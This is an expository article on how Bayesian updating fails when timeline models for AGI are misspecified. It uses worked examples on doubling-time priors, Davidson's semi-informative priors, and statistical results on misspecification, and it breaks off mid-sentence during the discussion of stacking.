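# Model misspecification and when surprising AI progress should discard a timeline model

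## Updating within a model and rejecting the model

A timeline model is a set of assumptions that yields probabilities for when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or some stage on the way to it, will arrive. AGI means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. People have made such forecasts for decades and have often had to revise them. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he predicted 2040, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

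When AI progress is faster or slower than a forecaster expected, the forecaster can keep the model and shift probability among the possibilities it already contains, or conclude that the model is wrong and that no such shift will produce a good forecast. The calculations for an update can look normal even when the forecaster should reject the model.

Forecasters build timeline models in quite different ways. Priors from elapsed effort, such as Tom Davidson's in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), start from how much research people have done and the fact that AGI has not yet arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes compute estimates, such as Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020, as projecting when computing power will match some anchor point, typically the capacity of the human brain. Other models extrapolate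 a measured trend in AI capability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) does this with the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Simulations of AI speeding up AI research, such as the AI Futures Model, use each gain in AI ability to update the pace of the research that produces the next gain.

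### Bayes' rule and the edge of the list

Take a forecaster who believes that AI capability doubles at a steady pace but does not know the pace. The doubling time is then a parameter: a quantity that the model leaves open and that data can help to settle. Before seeing the data, the forecaster spreads probability over the values the parameter might have. This is the prior. Each value, if true, would make some observations likely and others unlikely, and the probability that a value gave to what the forecaster then observed is its likelihood. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the probability of each value after the data are in. For a parameter $\theta$ and data $y$,

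$$P(\theta \mid y) = \frac{P(\theta)\,P(y \mid \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,P(y \mid \theta')}$$

The numerator multiplies the prior by the likelihood. The denominator adds up those products over every value on the list, so that the posterior probabilities sum to one. Dividing every product by the same total doesn't change the ranking of the values, but it hides how large the products were. Even if all of them are tiny, the posterior probabilities still sum to one.

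A value with a prior probability of zero keeps a posterior probability of zero whatever the data, because zero times any likelihood is zero. A model in this sense is a list (sometimes a continuous range) of possibilities, and it assigns zero probability to everything else. Gelman and Shalizi (2011) conclude in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that someone who learns only by Bayes' rule can never come to believe a truth that had a prior probability of zero.

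Real timeline models also give some values zero probability, and not always where a reader would look. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a simulation from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, draws its uncertain inputs from triangular distributions. The probability density in a triangular distribution rises from one end point to a peak, falls to the other end point, and is exactly zero beyond them. The simulation also uses the same growth rate for computing power in every run, 2.6-fold a year until 2029.

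### A worked example

Suppose a model allows three doubling times, 6, 7 or 8 months, and gives each a prior of one third. Measurements follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.5 months, so about 95% of them fall within a month of it. The forecaster then measures 3.6 months.

The example is invented, but its numbers are close to real ones. Kwa and colleagues at METR found that the time horizon of leading AI systems had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, or roughly 5.5 to 7.9 months. They were less rigid than the invented forecaster and noted that the trend might be speeding up. The doubling time was 143 days, or 4.7 months, for 2024 models alone, and about 70 days, or 2.3 months, on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of programming tasks. The invented reading of 3.6 months lies between those two.

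For a true doubling time $D$ and a reading $y$, the height of the bell curve is proportional to $e^{-2(y-D)^2}$. The reading of 3.6 differs from the three listed values by 2.4, 3.4 and 4.4 months. Each likelihood in the table is the curve's height at 3.6 divided by its peak height. This leaves out a constant that is the same in every row and cancels in Bayes' rule.

| Doubling time | Prior | Likelihood of 3.6 | Posterior | Chance of a reading of 3.6 or lower |
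|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1/3 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.99999 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 7 months | 1/3 | 9.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.000009 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 8 months | 1/3 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

A doubling time of 6 months is by far the best of the listed options, with the posterior favouring it over 7 by about 109,000 to 1, but it does not fit the data. The last column shows that even if the doubling time really were 6 months, a reading this low would occur only about 8 times in 10 million. A forecaster who looked only at the posterior column would miss this, because the posterior depends only on how the options compare with each other.

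If the forecaster had measured exactly 6.0 months, a perfect match for the first option, the odds of 6 over 7 would have been only 7.4 to 1 and the posterior for 6 would have been 88%. The actual reading, a terrible match, produces a posterior of 99.999%. Each further month by which the reading falls below the listed values multiplies the odds of 6 over 7 by another 55, so the model's posterior for 6 rises as the fit gets worse. Likewise, a reading of 10.4 months, from progress much slower than the model allowed, would favour 8 over 7 by the same 109,000 to 1. Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, makes the general point that the posterior shows which parameter values are "less bad" than the others, but not whether the least bad one is any good.

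The practical damage is to the forecast. Before the reading, the forecaster's average doubling time was 7 months. The reading was 3.6 months, but the update lowered the average only to 6 months, the shortest doubling time on the list and so the lowest the average could go. Capability grows 16-fold in two years if it doubles every 6 months, and about 100-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

The figure of 8 in 10 million is the probability of a reading of 3.6 months or lower if the doubling time is 6 months, which is different from the probability that the doubling time is 6 months given the reading. By itself, the figure is only a reason to suspect that something in the model is wrong, though formal tests of fit are built on numbers like it. The fault may lie in the assumed measurement error rather than in the list of doubling times. If the standard deviation is one month instead of half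 a month, the chance of such a reading under a true value of 6 rises ten-thousandfold, to 0.8%, and the odds of 6 over 7 drop to 18 to 1.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the human testers took. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, although the time horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3. Ten percent of 3.6 months is well under half a month, so the invented error is not unrealistically small. METR's harder tasks may have gone to stronger human testers, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for and that could change the doubling time.

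### What misspecification means

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson 2026) gives the standard definition, under which a model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters describes the process that generated the data. Nearly every model in use is misspecified in this sense, as Jewson, Gelman and Shalizi all accept. A forecaster needs to know whether the error is the kind that spoils the forecast, and for that it helps to separate three things that can go wrong.

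The mildest case is a badly estimated parameter. Suppose the true doubling time is 6 months, which is one of the model's candidate values, and the first reading happens to be 6.8. The posterior then favours 7 over 6 by 3.3 to 1. The model is sound, and the forecaster has had a slightly unlucky draw. Two more readings of 6.0 shift the odds to 16 to 1 in favour of 6. The remedy is to collect more data and keep updating in the same way.

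A prior can also be too narrow. Suppose capability does double at a steady pace and the errors are as described, but the true doubling time is 4 months and the forecaster's list goes no lower than 6. More readings then make things worse, because each one adds to the forecaster's confidence in 6. The problem is that the prior for 4 months was zero rather than merely small. Had the forecaster given 4 months a prior of just one in a thousand, alongside the original three values, the single reading of 3.6 would have raised its probability to 99.5%. *Simulation-based Inference for Cardiovascular Models* (2023), a study of models of blood circulation, makes the same distinction: a prior that fits the patients poorly does little harm so long as it gives some probability to the values that real patients have, or the measurement is informative.

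Whether a narrow prior counts as misspecification depends partly on how the model is defined. If the parameter can only be 6, 7 or 8, then no allowed value describes the data and Jewson's definition applies. If the parameter can be any positive number but the prior is zero everywhere except at those three values, the family of models contains the truth but the prior gives it zero probability. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior in both cases. Gelman and Shalizi count the prior as part of the model, to be checked like the rest of it. That seems sensible for timeline models, whose forecasts often depend mostly on the prior.

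The remaining failure is a model with the wrong structure. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Starting from 8 months, the first four doublings take 8, 7.2, 6.5 and 5.8 months. A forecaster who assumes a constant doubling time, even with a very wide prior, will estimate it at about 6.9 months and expect the next four doublings to take 27.5 months, when they actually take 18. Widening the prior does not help because the model still treats the doubling time as constant. Jewson notes that the influence of a prior fades as data accumulate, but more data generally cannot correct a misspecified likelihood.

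Structural doubts of this kind apply to capability trends. AI Futures Project argues that time horizons should eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that outperforms humans on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. It also expects that limits on chips, investment and energy could slow the trend. A forecast that assumes a constant doubling time could therefore predict progress that is too slow or too fast.

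### Larger models turn some rejections into updates

Now suppose the forecaster starts with a longer list of 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 months, all equally likely, with the same measurement error. The reading of 3.6 gives a posterior of 59% for 4 months, 39% for 3 and just under 2% for 5. The original three values together get about 1 part in 124,000. The reading fits this model well, since a true value of 4 months would produce a reading of 3.6 or lower about one time in five. The same reading that called for rejecting the model with the short list therefore calls for only an ordinary update with the longer one.

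The conclusion barely depends on the equal priors, which are open to the fair objection that anybody can add the right answer after seeing the data. The original three values would remain more probable than the three faster ones only if the forecaster had given the faster ones a combined prior below 1 in 124,000 before the reading. Few people who think about AI could defend a prior that low.

A model's structural assumptions can be handled the same way. If a second parameter sets how much shorter each doubling time is than the last, a steady pace is the special case in which that parameter is zero. The AI Futures Model does something close to this by letting users choose a trend that is exponential, faster than exponential or slower. Kruschke demonstrates the method on artificial data that follow a slight curve, which no straight line can fit properly. Adding a term for curvature lets him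 estimate whether the line is straight, and the coefficient is between 0.20 and 0.26, clearly different from zero.

Gelman and Shalizi describe a less tidy case from Gelman's research with several colleagues on American voters. The researchers' first model let each state lean towards one party or the other but assumed that income affected votes equally everywhere. Graphs of the survey data against the fitted curves showed that it did not. They then let the effect of income vary by state, and found a much wider gap between how rich and poor people voted in Mississippi than in Connecticut. The old model is a special case of the new one, in which income has the same effect in every state, but the researchers came up with the new model by looking at graphs, not by applying Bayes' rule.

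The line between updating and rejecting therefore depends on which models someone has written down. The statistician Mark Schervish, whom Gelman and Shalizi quote, concluded that one cannot reject a list containing every model one would consider, and that anyone with other possibilities in mind should add them to the list and update over it. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can write down every model that might be right, and that scientists lose faith in a theory before they have a replacement. By the early twentieth century, the orbit of Mercury, the photoelectric effect and several other anomalies had shown that Newtonian physics needed modifying, though relativity and quantum mechanics had not yet been developed. The forecaster with the short list is in a similar position but has less evidence. A reading of 3.6 is reason enough to distrust the list, but one reading cannot show whether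 the missing model is a faster steady pace or an accelerating one.

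## What a prior over AGI dates can learn from

The forecaster with three doubling times assumed too much about the pace of progress. Tom Davidson's semi-informative prior assumes almost nothing about it. Davidson asks the reader to imagine someone who goes into isolation in 1956, the year AI research is usually said to have begun. Once a year this person receives figures for the researchers and computing power going into AI, and learns whether AGI exists yet. What probability should the person give, in 2021, to AGI arriving by some later year? (AGI here must also do each task for no more money than a human would cost.)

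Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI is 8% by the end of 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and about 20% by 2100. Epoch AI's explanation of the model, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), reports that the cumulative probability reaches 10% around 2044 and 50% only after 2100.

### From Laplace's rule to four inputs

The model starts from a puzzle by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The sun has risen on each of the last $N$ days, and an observer who knows nothing else wants to know the probability that it will rise tomorrow. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, $p$, and assumed that every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start. Bayes' rule then gives $(N+1)/(N+2)$, as though the observer had also seen two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without.

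For AGI, each year of research can count as a trial. After 64 years of failure from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. But in 1956 it would have given a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length: it is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones. Anyone in 1956 who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have rejected these numbers, and the 20% estimate still reflects that excess optimism.

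Davidson keeps Laplace's method but turns its fixed assumptions into four inputs. The most important is the first-trial probability, the chance that the first attempt succeeds. He replaces Laplace's 1/2 with 1/300 for a year of research, and considers anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable. He bases these numbers on comparisons between AGI and other things people have tried to achieve. For example, eleven successes of established scientific fields took a median of 75 years, and an unsolved notable conjecture in mathematics has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in a given year. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and says others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

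The number of virtual successes determines how firmly the forecaster holds that first estimate. Laplace's imaginary sunrise is one virtual success. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 100 trials then fail. The estimate for the next trial falls to 1/110 with ten virtual successes, 1/200 with one, and 1/1100 with 0.1. Davidson mostly uses one virtual success.

The regime start-time is the date from which failures to develop AGI count as evidence. It is usually 1956, but he also tries 2000, around when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the later start raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 12%, because it leaves out 44 years of failure.

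Finally, the trial definition is what counts as one attempt. Davidson uses three: a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far, and a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. Researcher-years and computing power have been growing fast, so the definitions based on them give more attempts before 2036. The central estimates of the probability of AGI by then are 4% for calendar years, 8% for researcher-years and 15% for computing power. The overall estimate of 8% starts with a tenth of the weight on AGI being impossible and the rest split equally among the three definitions.

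### What 64 years of failure are worth

Davidson describes the uncertainty about $p$ with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is the number of virtual successes and $\beta$ the number of virtual failures, the first-trial probability is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Write $\gamma$ for its inverse, so that a first-trial probability of 1/300 means $\gamma = 300$. After $n$ failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is

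$$E(p) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+n} = \frac{1}{\gamma + n/\alpha}$$

In the second form, $\gamma$ is how hard AGI looked before anyone tried, and $n/\alpha$ is the difficulty added by the failures.

With one virtual success, the chance of a long run of failures is also simple. If all earlier trials have failed, trial $j$ fails with probability $(\beta+j-1)/(\beta+j)$. When these fractions are multiplied together, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving

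$$P(n \text{ failures}) = \frac{\beta}{\beta+1}\times\frac{\beta+1}{\beta+2}\times\dots\times\frac{\beta+n-1}{\beta+n} = \frac{\beta}{\beta+n}$$

In the central case, the first-trial probability is 1/300, so $\beta = 299$. The chance of 64 failures in a row was 299/363, or 82%, so a forecaster with this prior should have expected that AGI would not exist in 2020. After those failures, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/364. The chance of 16 more failures is 363/379, which leaves a 16/379, or 4.2%, chance of AGI by 2036.

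Under the same prior, the chance in 1956 of AGI arriving within sixteen years was 5.1%. Sixty-four years without AGI lowered the chance for a sixteen-year period by less than one percentage point, to 4.2%. That figure is low almost entirely because of the first-trial probability, which Davidson chose by judgement. Changing that input from 1/1000 to 1/100 raises the result from 1.5% to 8.9%.

### Updating over several priors

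A forecaster who can't settle on one first-trial probability can spread weight over several and update the weights using the record. Davidson calls this a hyperprior, a prior over priors. The table starts with equal weights on three candidates. It treats each calendar year from 1956 as a trial and assumes one virtual success.

| First-trial probability | Weight in 1956 | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
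|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1/3 | 12% | 7.4% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 1/3 | 61% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1000 | 1/3 | 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

The new weights are proportional to the likelihoods in the third column. Averaging the last column with these weights gives a 5.4% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal.

Davidson at first thought this reweighting was optional, but changed his mind after working through an example. A button either makes a sound on half of all presses or never makes one, and Alex gives each theory 50%. If Alex never revises those weights, the chance of a sound on the next press stays at 25% after every silent press. That implies a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses, which contradicts Alex's 50% confidence that the button can never make one.

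Updating the hyperprior is the same operation as choosing between doubling times of 6, 7 and 8 months. Here, though, the candidates fit the data, since the average probability they gave to 64 years without AGI was 56%.

That is a weak test, because a first-trial probability of one in a million would also have passed it, giving almost 100% likelihood to the absence of AGI so far. Every year without AGI shifts weight towards whichever prior gave AGI the smallest chance of arriving that year, so until AGI arrives, the record can only favour slow priors over fast ones. Faster growth in researchers or computing power can still raise the forecast by increasing the number of future trials. Davidson's central calculation assumes that the largest training run will cost $1 billion by 2036, and a forecaster who expected more spending would get a higher probability of AGI. But if the extra trials happen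 and AGI still doesn't arrive, they count as extra failures.

### The evidence the model leaves out

Someone in isolation since 1956 has not seen what AI systems can do, and Davidson excludes that evidence on purpose. His list of exclusions covers:

- the achievements and methods of AI research, including any extrapolation of its progress or comparison of AI with human abilities
- estimates of how much of the way to AGI researchers have come
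- estimates of the computing power AGI would need
- comparisons between AI systems and the brain
- AI researchers' own opinions about dates
- physical limits and theorems from computer science

The prior cannot use even the modest argument that the systems of 2020 were too far from AGI for it to arrive before 2023. He relaxes this rule for the priors that count computing power. Some of them use estimates of the computation in a human childhood or in all of evolution, which he admits departs somewhat from the spirit of the exercise.

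Because of the exclusions, AI progress cannot offset the fall in the forecast probability as years pass without AGI. In the central calendar-year case, five more years without AGI after 2020 reduce the chance of arrival by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.9%, mostly because less time remains. Davidson's overall figure falls from 8.0% to 4.6% when he assumes no AGI by 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of leading AI systems doubled about every seven months during most of those five years.

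To update on a benchmark result, a forecaster needs the probability of that result under each value of $p$, but the model gives probabilities only for whether AGI arrives. A forecaster who leaves the forecast unchanged after a surprising result in effect assumes that the result was equally probable whether AGI is easy or hard to build. That assumption is a substantive claim about AI, and it is hard to believe for most impressive results.

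A solved problem or a record score therefore cannot confirm or refute the semi-informative prior. A forecaster may still have good reason to set the prior aside if better evidence is available. Davidson says that nobody should use such a prior to predict when the next iPhone will be released once the date is public, and that it is better to extrapolate a steady trend directly, such as the number of transistors on a chip.

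### Linking progress to arrival

The simplest way to let the model respond to progress is to add the likelihood of one milestone under each candidate prior. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster judges that AI researchers had a 60% chance of reaching some milestone by 2020 if the first-trial probability is 1/10, a 30% chance if it is 1/100, and a 10% chance if it is 1/1000. Suppose also that the milestone matters only as evidence about how hard AGI is. The calculation is then the same as in the table above, with one more likelihood.

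If researchers reached the milestone, the weights of 7.4%, 36% and 56% become 21%, 52% and 27%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 5.4% to 8.8%. If they missed it, the chance falls to 4.5%. A forecaster who thinks the milestone is weaker evidence about AGI might instead set the chances of reaching it at 40%, 35% and 30%, and success would then raise the forecast only to 5.9%. Two people who agree on the prior and the benchmark result can therefore still disagree about the update if they disagree about how strongly the milestone is related to AGI.

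Adding a link also means that observations can suggest the model is wrong. Suppose the milestone had a 1% chance under all three priors and researchers reached it anyway. Since the likelihoods are equal, the weights don't change and the forecast stays at 5.4%. But the model gave the milestone only a 1% chance, so the forecaster should suspect the link, the list of priors, or both.

A model can also link milestones to AGI by treating them as parts of it. Davidson's conjunctive model assumes that AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own semi-informative prior. In an illustration where each part has Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2 and 64 years of failure, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one part remains, 4% if two do and 0.8% if three do. Completing one of two missing parts would therefore multiply the forecast by five.

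This link also makes the strong assumption that the parts are independent. If researchers had completed 997 of 1,000 parts, the forecast would be the same as if they had started with only three and completed none. Most people would take 997 successes as a sign that the last three were manageable. Davidson acknowledges that this assumption is aggressive, and in his main results he avoids saying how many parts remain.

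### Repeated trials and the factor of two

Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that every trial has the same chance of success. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, one reader argued that early attempts at an invention have essentially no chance, and that success becomes likely only once the prerequisites are in place. The reader gave the example of the light bulb, which went into mass production nearly a century after the first research prototype. On this view, a model with a constant chance per attempt might describe Edison's own trials, but not the whole century.

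One academic reviewer of Davidson's report made the related objection that if AGI needs three breakthroughs, the forecaster has to recalculate the inputs after each one, and that a government hostile to AI research could also change the chance of success. Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, remarked that less-than-ideal mathematical papers scatter their key assumptions through the text, so readers have to search for them. Davidson defends the trial assumption most fully in his twelfth appendix and returns to the objection in his reply to two other reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser.

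Davidson concedes that, with one calendar year per trial, his main model makes AGI more likely in the first year of research than in any later year, which is plainly wrong. He replies that a forecaster can start counting later, once success has become possible, or can switch to a model in which AGI has several parts or stages. He also argues that the story about trials doesn't matter much, because any reasonable distribution over dates would change the result by less than a factor of two if it kept the same assumptions about AGI's difficulty, what past failure shows and how fast research inputs will grow.

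His comparisons support the third reply fairly well. He varies the number of independent parts while holding fixed the chance of AGI within the first 100 years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 in the original model, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. At 1/1000 it rises from 1.5% to 2.9%, which is close to the limit. In simulations where the stages must come in order, the yearly chances are also within about a factor of two of the original model's after about 50 years.

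Davidson tried only a few alternatives and does not claim to have proved the point. The result also depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. If a forecaster fixes the chance of AGI within 500 years rather than 100, and sets that chance low enough, a model with a hundred parts can give AGI almost no chance of arriving in the first century. Davidson thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident in that view but reasonable to give it some weight.

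A larger limitation is that all these comparisons use the same information. The models agree because none of them includes how many stages remain, and in the illustration above the forecast changes fivefold for each part known to be missing. Davidson also excludes any distribution that singles out 2020 to 2036 as especially likely or unlikely for AGI, because someone who knows nothing about AI's achievements would have no reason to choose one. Evidence about those achievements could supply a reason. The factor of two therefore describes only how much the forecast depends on the shape of the curve, and new evidence could justify a larger change.

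Davidson's other defence is that the prior is only a starting point. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, his summary on the site of Coefficient Giving, the funder he worked for, presents it as one of several approaches to the problem, alongside Cotra's more detailed estimate of what AGI would require. A forecaster who starts at 5% can ask whether the remaining evidence supports a higher or lower probability. That is a sensible use of the number, and it answers the objection that the model ignores most of what people know about AI.

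Davidson's report leaves the forecaster to work out how large each adjustment should be. He suggests moving towards expert surveys, or towards Cotra's somewhat higher probabilities, to the extent that one trusts them, but he gives no likelihoods for either. His priors based on computing power also use forecasts of computing prices and future spending from a draft of Cotra's report, so a forecaster who treats her estimate as independent evidence counts those forecasts twice.

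## What Bayesian updating does when every candidate model is wrong

Suppose a forecaster considers only doubling times of 6, 7 and 8 months. If the true doubling time is shorter than 6 months, more readings only make the forecaster surer of 6. More generally, anyone who applies Bayes' rule without ever checking whether the model fits usually becomes almost certain of the least wrong candidate, even if it is far from the truth.

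### The closest candidate wins

Statisticians often measure how wrong a candidate is by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For each possible observation, divide its true probability by the probability the candidate gives it, and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the observations that the true process produces. If $g$ is the true distribution and $f$ is the candidate,

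$$D(g,f) = \sum_x g(x)\,\log\frac{g(x)}{f(x)}$$

The divergence is zero if the candidate matches the truth and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the candidate rules out something that can happen.

Suppose a coin is fair, but a forecaster considers only two possibilities, a 0.3 chance of heads and a 0.6 chance. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.087 for the first candidate and 0.020 for the second. Each toss adds the difference, 0.067 on average, to the logarithm of the odds in favour of 0.6. If 100 tosses give 50 heads, the odds are

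$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.3}\right)^{50}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.7}\right)^{50} \approx 794 \text{ to } 1$$

A forecaster who started with equal weights now gives 0.6 a probability of 99.9%. Luck can delay this. A fair coin gives 44 heads or fewer in 100 tosses about 14% of the time, which would leave 0.3 ahead. After 1,000 tosses, 0.3 is ahead in fewer than one run in 2,000.

The forecasts get worse as the forecaster updates. Equal weights on 0.3 and 0.6 imply a 45% chance of heads, 5 percentage points below the true 50%. Near-certainty about 0.6 implies a chance of about 60%, which is 10 points too high. The forecaster would now pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin lands heads, and would lose an average of 10 cents per ticket at that price.

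Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, established the general result that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the candidates with the smallest divergence from the truth as data accumulate. Only the difference between divergences matters, so the favored candidate can still be very far from the truth. If the candidate probabilities of heads for the fair coin are 0.9 and 0.95, then 50 heads in 100 tosses give odds of about 75 trillion to 1 in favor of 0.9.

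Closeness here is measured with a logarithm, so the penalty on a candidate grows without limit as the probability it gave to an event that happened approaches zero. Jewson notes that removing one outlier can therefore change which parameter value is closest. A timeline model that describes ordinary years well but gives a sudden jump almost no probability could score worse than a much vaguer model after a single jump.

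### Equally wrong candidates

Now suppose the candidates for the fair coin are 0.4 and 0.6. They are equally wrong, so tosses can't show which is better, however many there are. But the posterior does not stay near 50%, because every head multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5 and every tail divides them by 1.5. The odds therefore depend only on the lead of heads over tails. Getting 506 heads in 1,000 tosses is ordinary for a fair coin, but it gives 0.6 a posterior of 99.2%.

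Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, calculated how often this happens. One candidate or the other has a posterior above 99% in about 73% of runs after 1,000 tosses, and in 99% of runs after a million. The posterior need not settle down, as Berk also showed with his own example. The lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so someone who tosses the coin for long enough will become almost certain of 0.6, then of 0.4, and so on.

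Making one candidate slightly better doesn't quickly remove the problem. Yang and Zhu replaced 0.4 with 0.42, which is closer to the truth than 0.6 and must eventually be favored. After 1,000 tosses, 0.6 still had a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of runs. This happened only when the two candidates erred in opposite directions. When Yang and Zhu compared 0.4 with 0.42, both of which are too low, the better one dominated.

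Yang and Zhu were trying to explain a puzzle in evolutionary biology, where Bayesian methods often give almost complete certainty to one family tree of species. Biologists commonly print a branch's probability only when it is below 100%, because most estimates are 100%. Yet different assumptions about how DNA evolves can produce conflicting trees from the same data, each with very strong support.

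### Intervals of the wrong width

A forecaster with a continuous range of candidates usually reports an interval, such as the range containing 95% of the posterior probability. If the model is correct and the sample is large, this interval will contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that this guarantee fails when the model is wrong. The posterior still approaches a bell curve centred close to the best available value, but it can be too narrow or too wide.

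Their simplest example is a model that estimates the mean of some measurements and assumes their standard deviation is 1. After $n$ measurements, the model's 95% interval extends $1.96/\sqrt{n}$ on either side of the average. If the true standard deviation is $\sigma$, it should extend $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The scatter in the data has no effect on the interval's width, which depends only on $n$ and the assumed standard deviation.

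If the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, the 95% interval contains the true mean only 67% of the time. More data narrow the interval without improving that percentage. The doubling-time forecaster would have this problem if the measurement error were one month instead of half a month. Treating related readings as independent also makes intervals too narrow, because ten benchmark scores from the same few AI systems contain less information than ten unrelated scores.

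### A regression that got worse with better candidates available

In the coin examples, the truth was missing from the list. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed that updating can predict badly even when the list contains the right prediction rule and only the assumed noise is wrong.

They simulated an outcome that depended on four input variables, each with a coefficient of 0.1, plus random noise. The candidate models used between zero and 50 of the available variables, and all of them assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere. This assumption was true in one version of the experiment. In the other version, a coin toss decided whether a data point had every input and the outcome exactly equal to zero, or followed the original rule with twice the noise variance. The doubling kept the overall noise variance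 the same.

Standard updating did very well when the noise assumption was true, but when it was false, standard updating chose models with far too many variables, predicted badly and underestimated its own errors. This happened even though the points at zero lie exactly on the correct regression line. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, and took much longer to do so when the list went up to 100 variables instead of 50. With the correct noise assumption, the extra candidates did no harm. A longer list fixed the doubling-time forecast, but it can make results worse if every model on it shares the same mistake.

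The trouble arises because a blend of bad candidates can be closer to the truth than the best single candidate. Averaging complicated curves that agree at zero and disagree elsewhere produces a forecast that is confident at zero and uncertain elsewhere. That resembles the real pattern of noise, which no single candidate could represent. The blend therefore gave high probability to the data even though its central predictions were poor. After about 90 observations in one run, it had beaten the best single candidate by a margin that had a probability below 1 in 10 trillion under the model and prior.

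Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose a hard case. They could test only finite lists and samples, so they did not prove that the failure would be permanent with unlimited variables. They also cite preliminary work in which Rianne de Heide found similar overfitting in temperature records from Seattle airport and air-pollution data from London.

### Slower updating

Their repair was to make the data count for less. Tempered updating raises each likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate:

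$$P_\eta(\theta \mid y) = \frac{P(\theta)\,P(y \mid \theta)^{\eta}}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,P(y \mid \theta')^{\eta}}$$

A learning rate of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a rate of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. At a rate of 0.1, 100 independent observations count as much as 10 would under Bayes' rule.

Grünwald and van Ommen chose the rate with a procedure called SafeBayes. For each rate on a grid, it goes through the data in order and measures how well individual candidates drawn from the posterior so far predict the next observation. It then picks the rate with the smallest total loss. Each candidate is scored on its own, so a blend of bad candidates gets no credit. SafeBayes needed about twice as much data to reach a given accuracy when the noise assumption was false as when it was true. That is as good as one could expect, since half the points in the first case carried almost no information.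 When the noise assumption was true, SafeBayes did only slightly worse than standard updating. Choosing the rate by a standard Bayesian method failed badly.

However, tempering does not change which candidate is closest to the truth or supply a missing one. For the coin with candidates 0.3 and 0.6, a learning rate of 0.1 cuts the odds after 100 tosses from 794 to 1 to about 2 to 1, but the odds return to 794 to 1 after 1,000 tosses if half are heads. With candidate doubling times of 6, 7 and 8 months, no learning rate would let the forecaster predict a doubling time shorter than 6 months. Jewson adds that a single rate cannot in general correct the interval widths for every parameter at once, because the model's interval may be too narrow for one parameter and too wide for another.

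### Combining predictions when the truth is not on the list

The statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith called a problem M-closed if one of the candidate models is true, although nobody knows which. They called it M-open if the forecaster knows that none of the candidates is true and cannot write down the true model. In an intermediate case, M-complete, the forecaster has a fuller model in mind but uses simpler ones for convenience. Forecasting AGI is M-open, since nobody believes that any existing timeline model describes exactly how AI research works.

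In both settings a forecaster can use Bayesian model averaging, which weights each candidate's predictions by its posterior probability. In the M-closed case this is the right method if the priors are right, and the weights should eventually settle on the true model. In the M-open case, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) point out in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* that the weights still settle on one model, the one closest to the truth, and the average becomes that model's prediction.

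Yao and colleagues recommend stacking instead, which chooses the weights that make the combined prediction as good as possible. It leaves out each observation in turn, asks each model $M_k$ to predict it from the rest, and finds the weights $w_k$, none negative and adding up to one, that maximise

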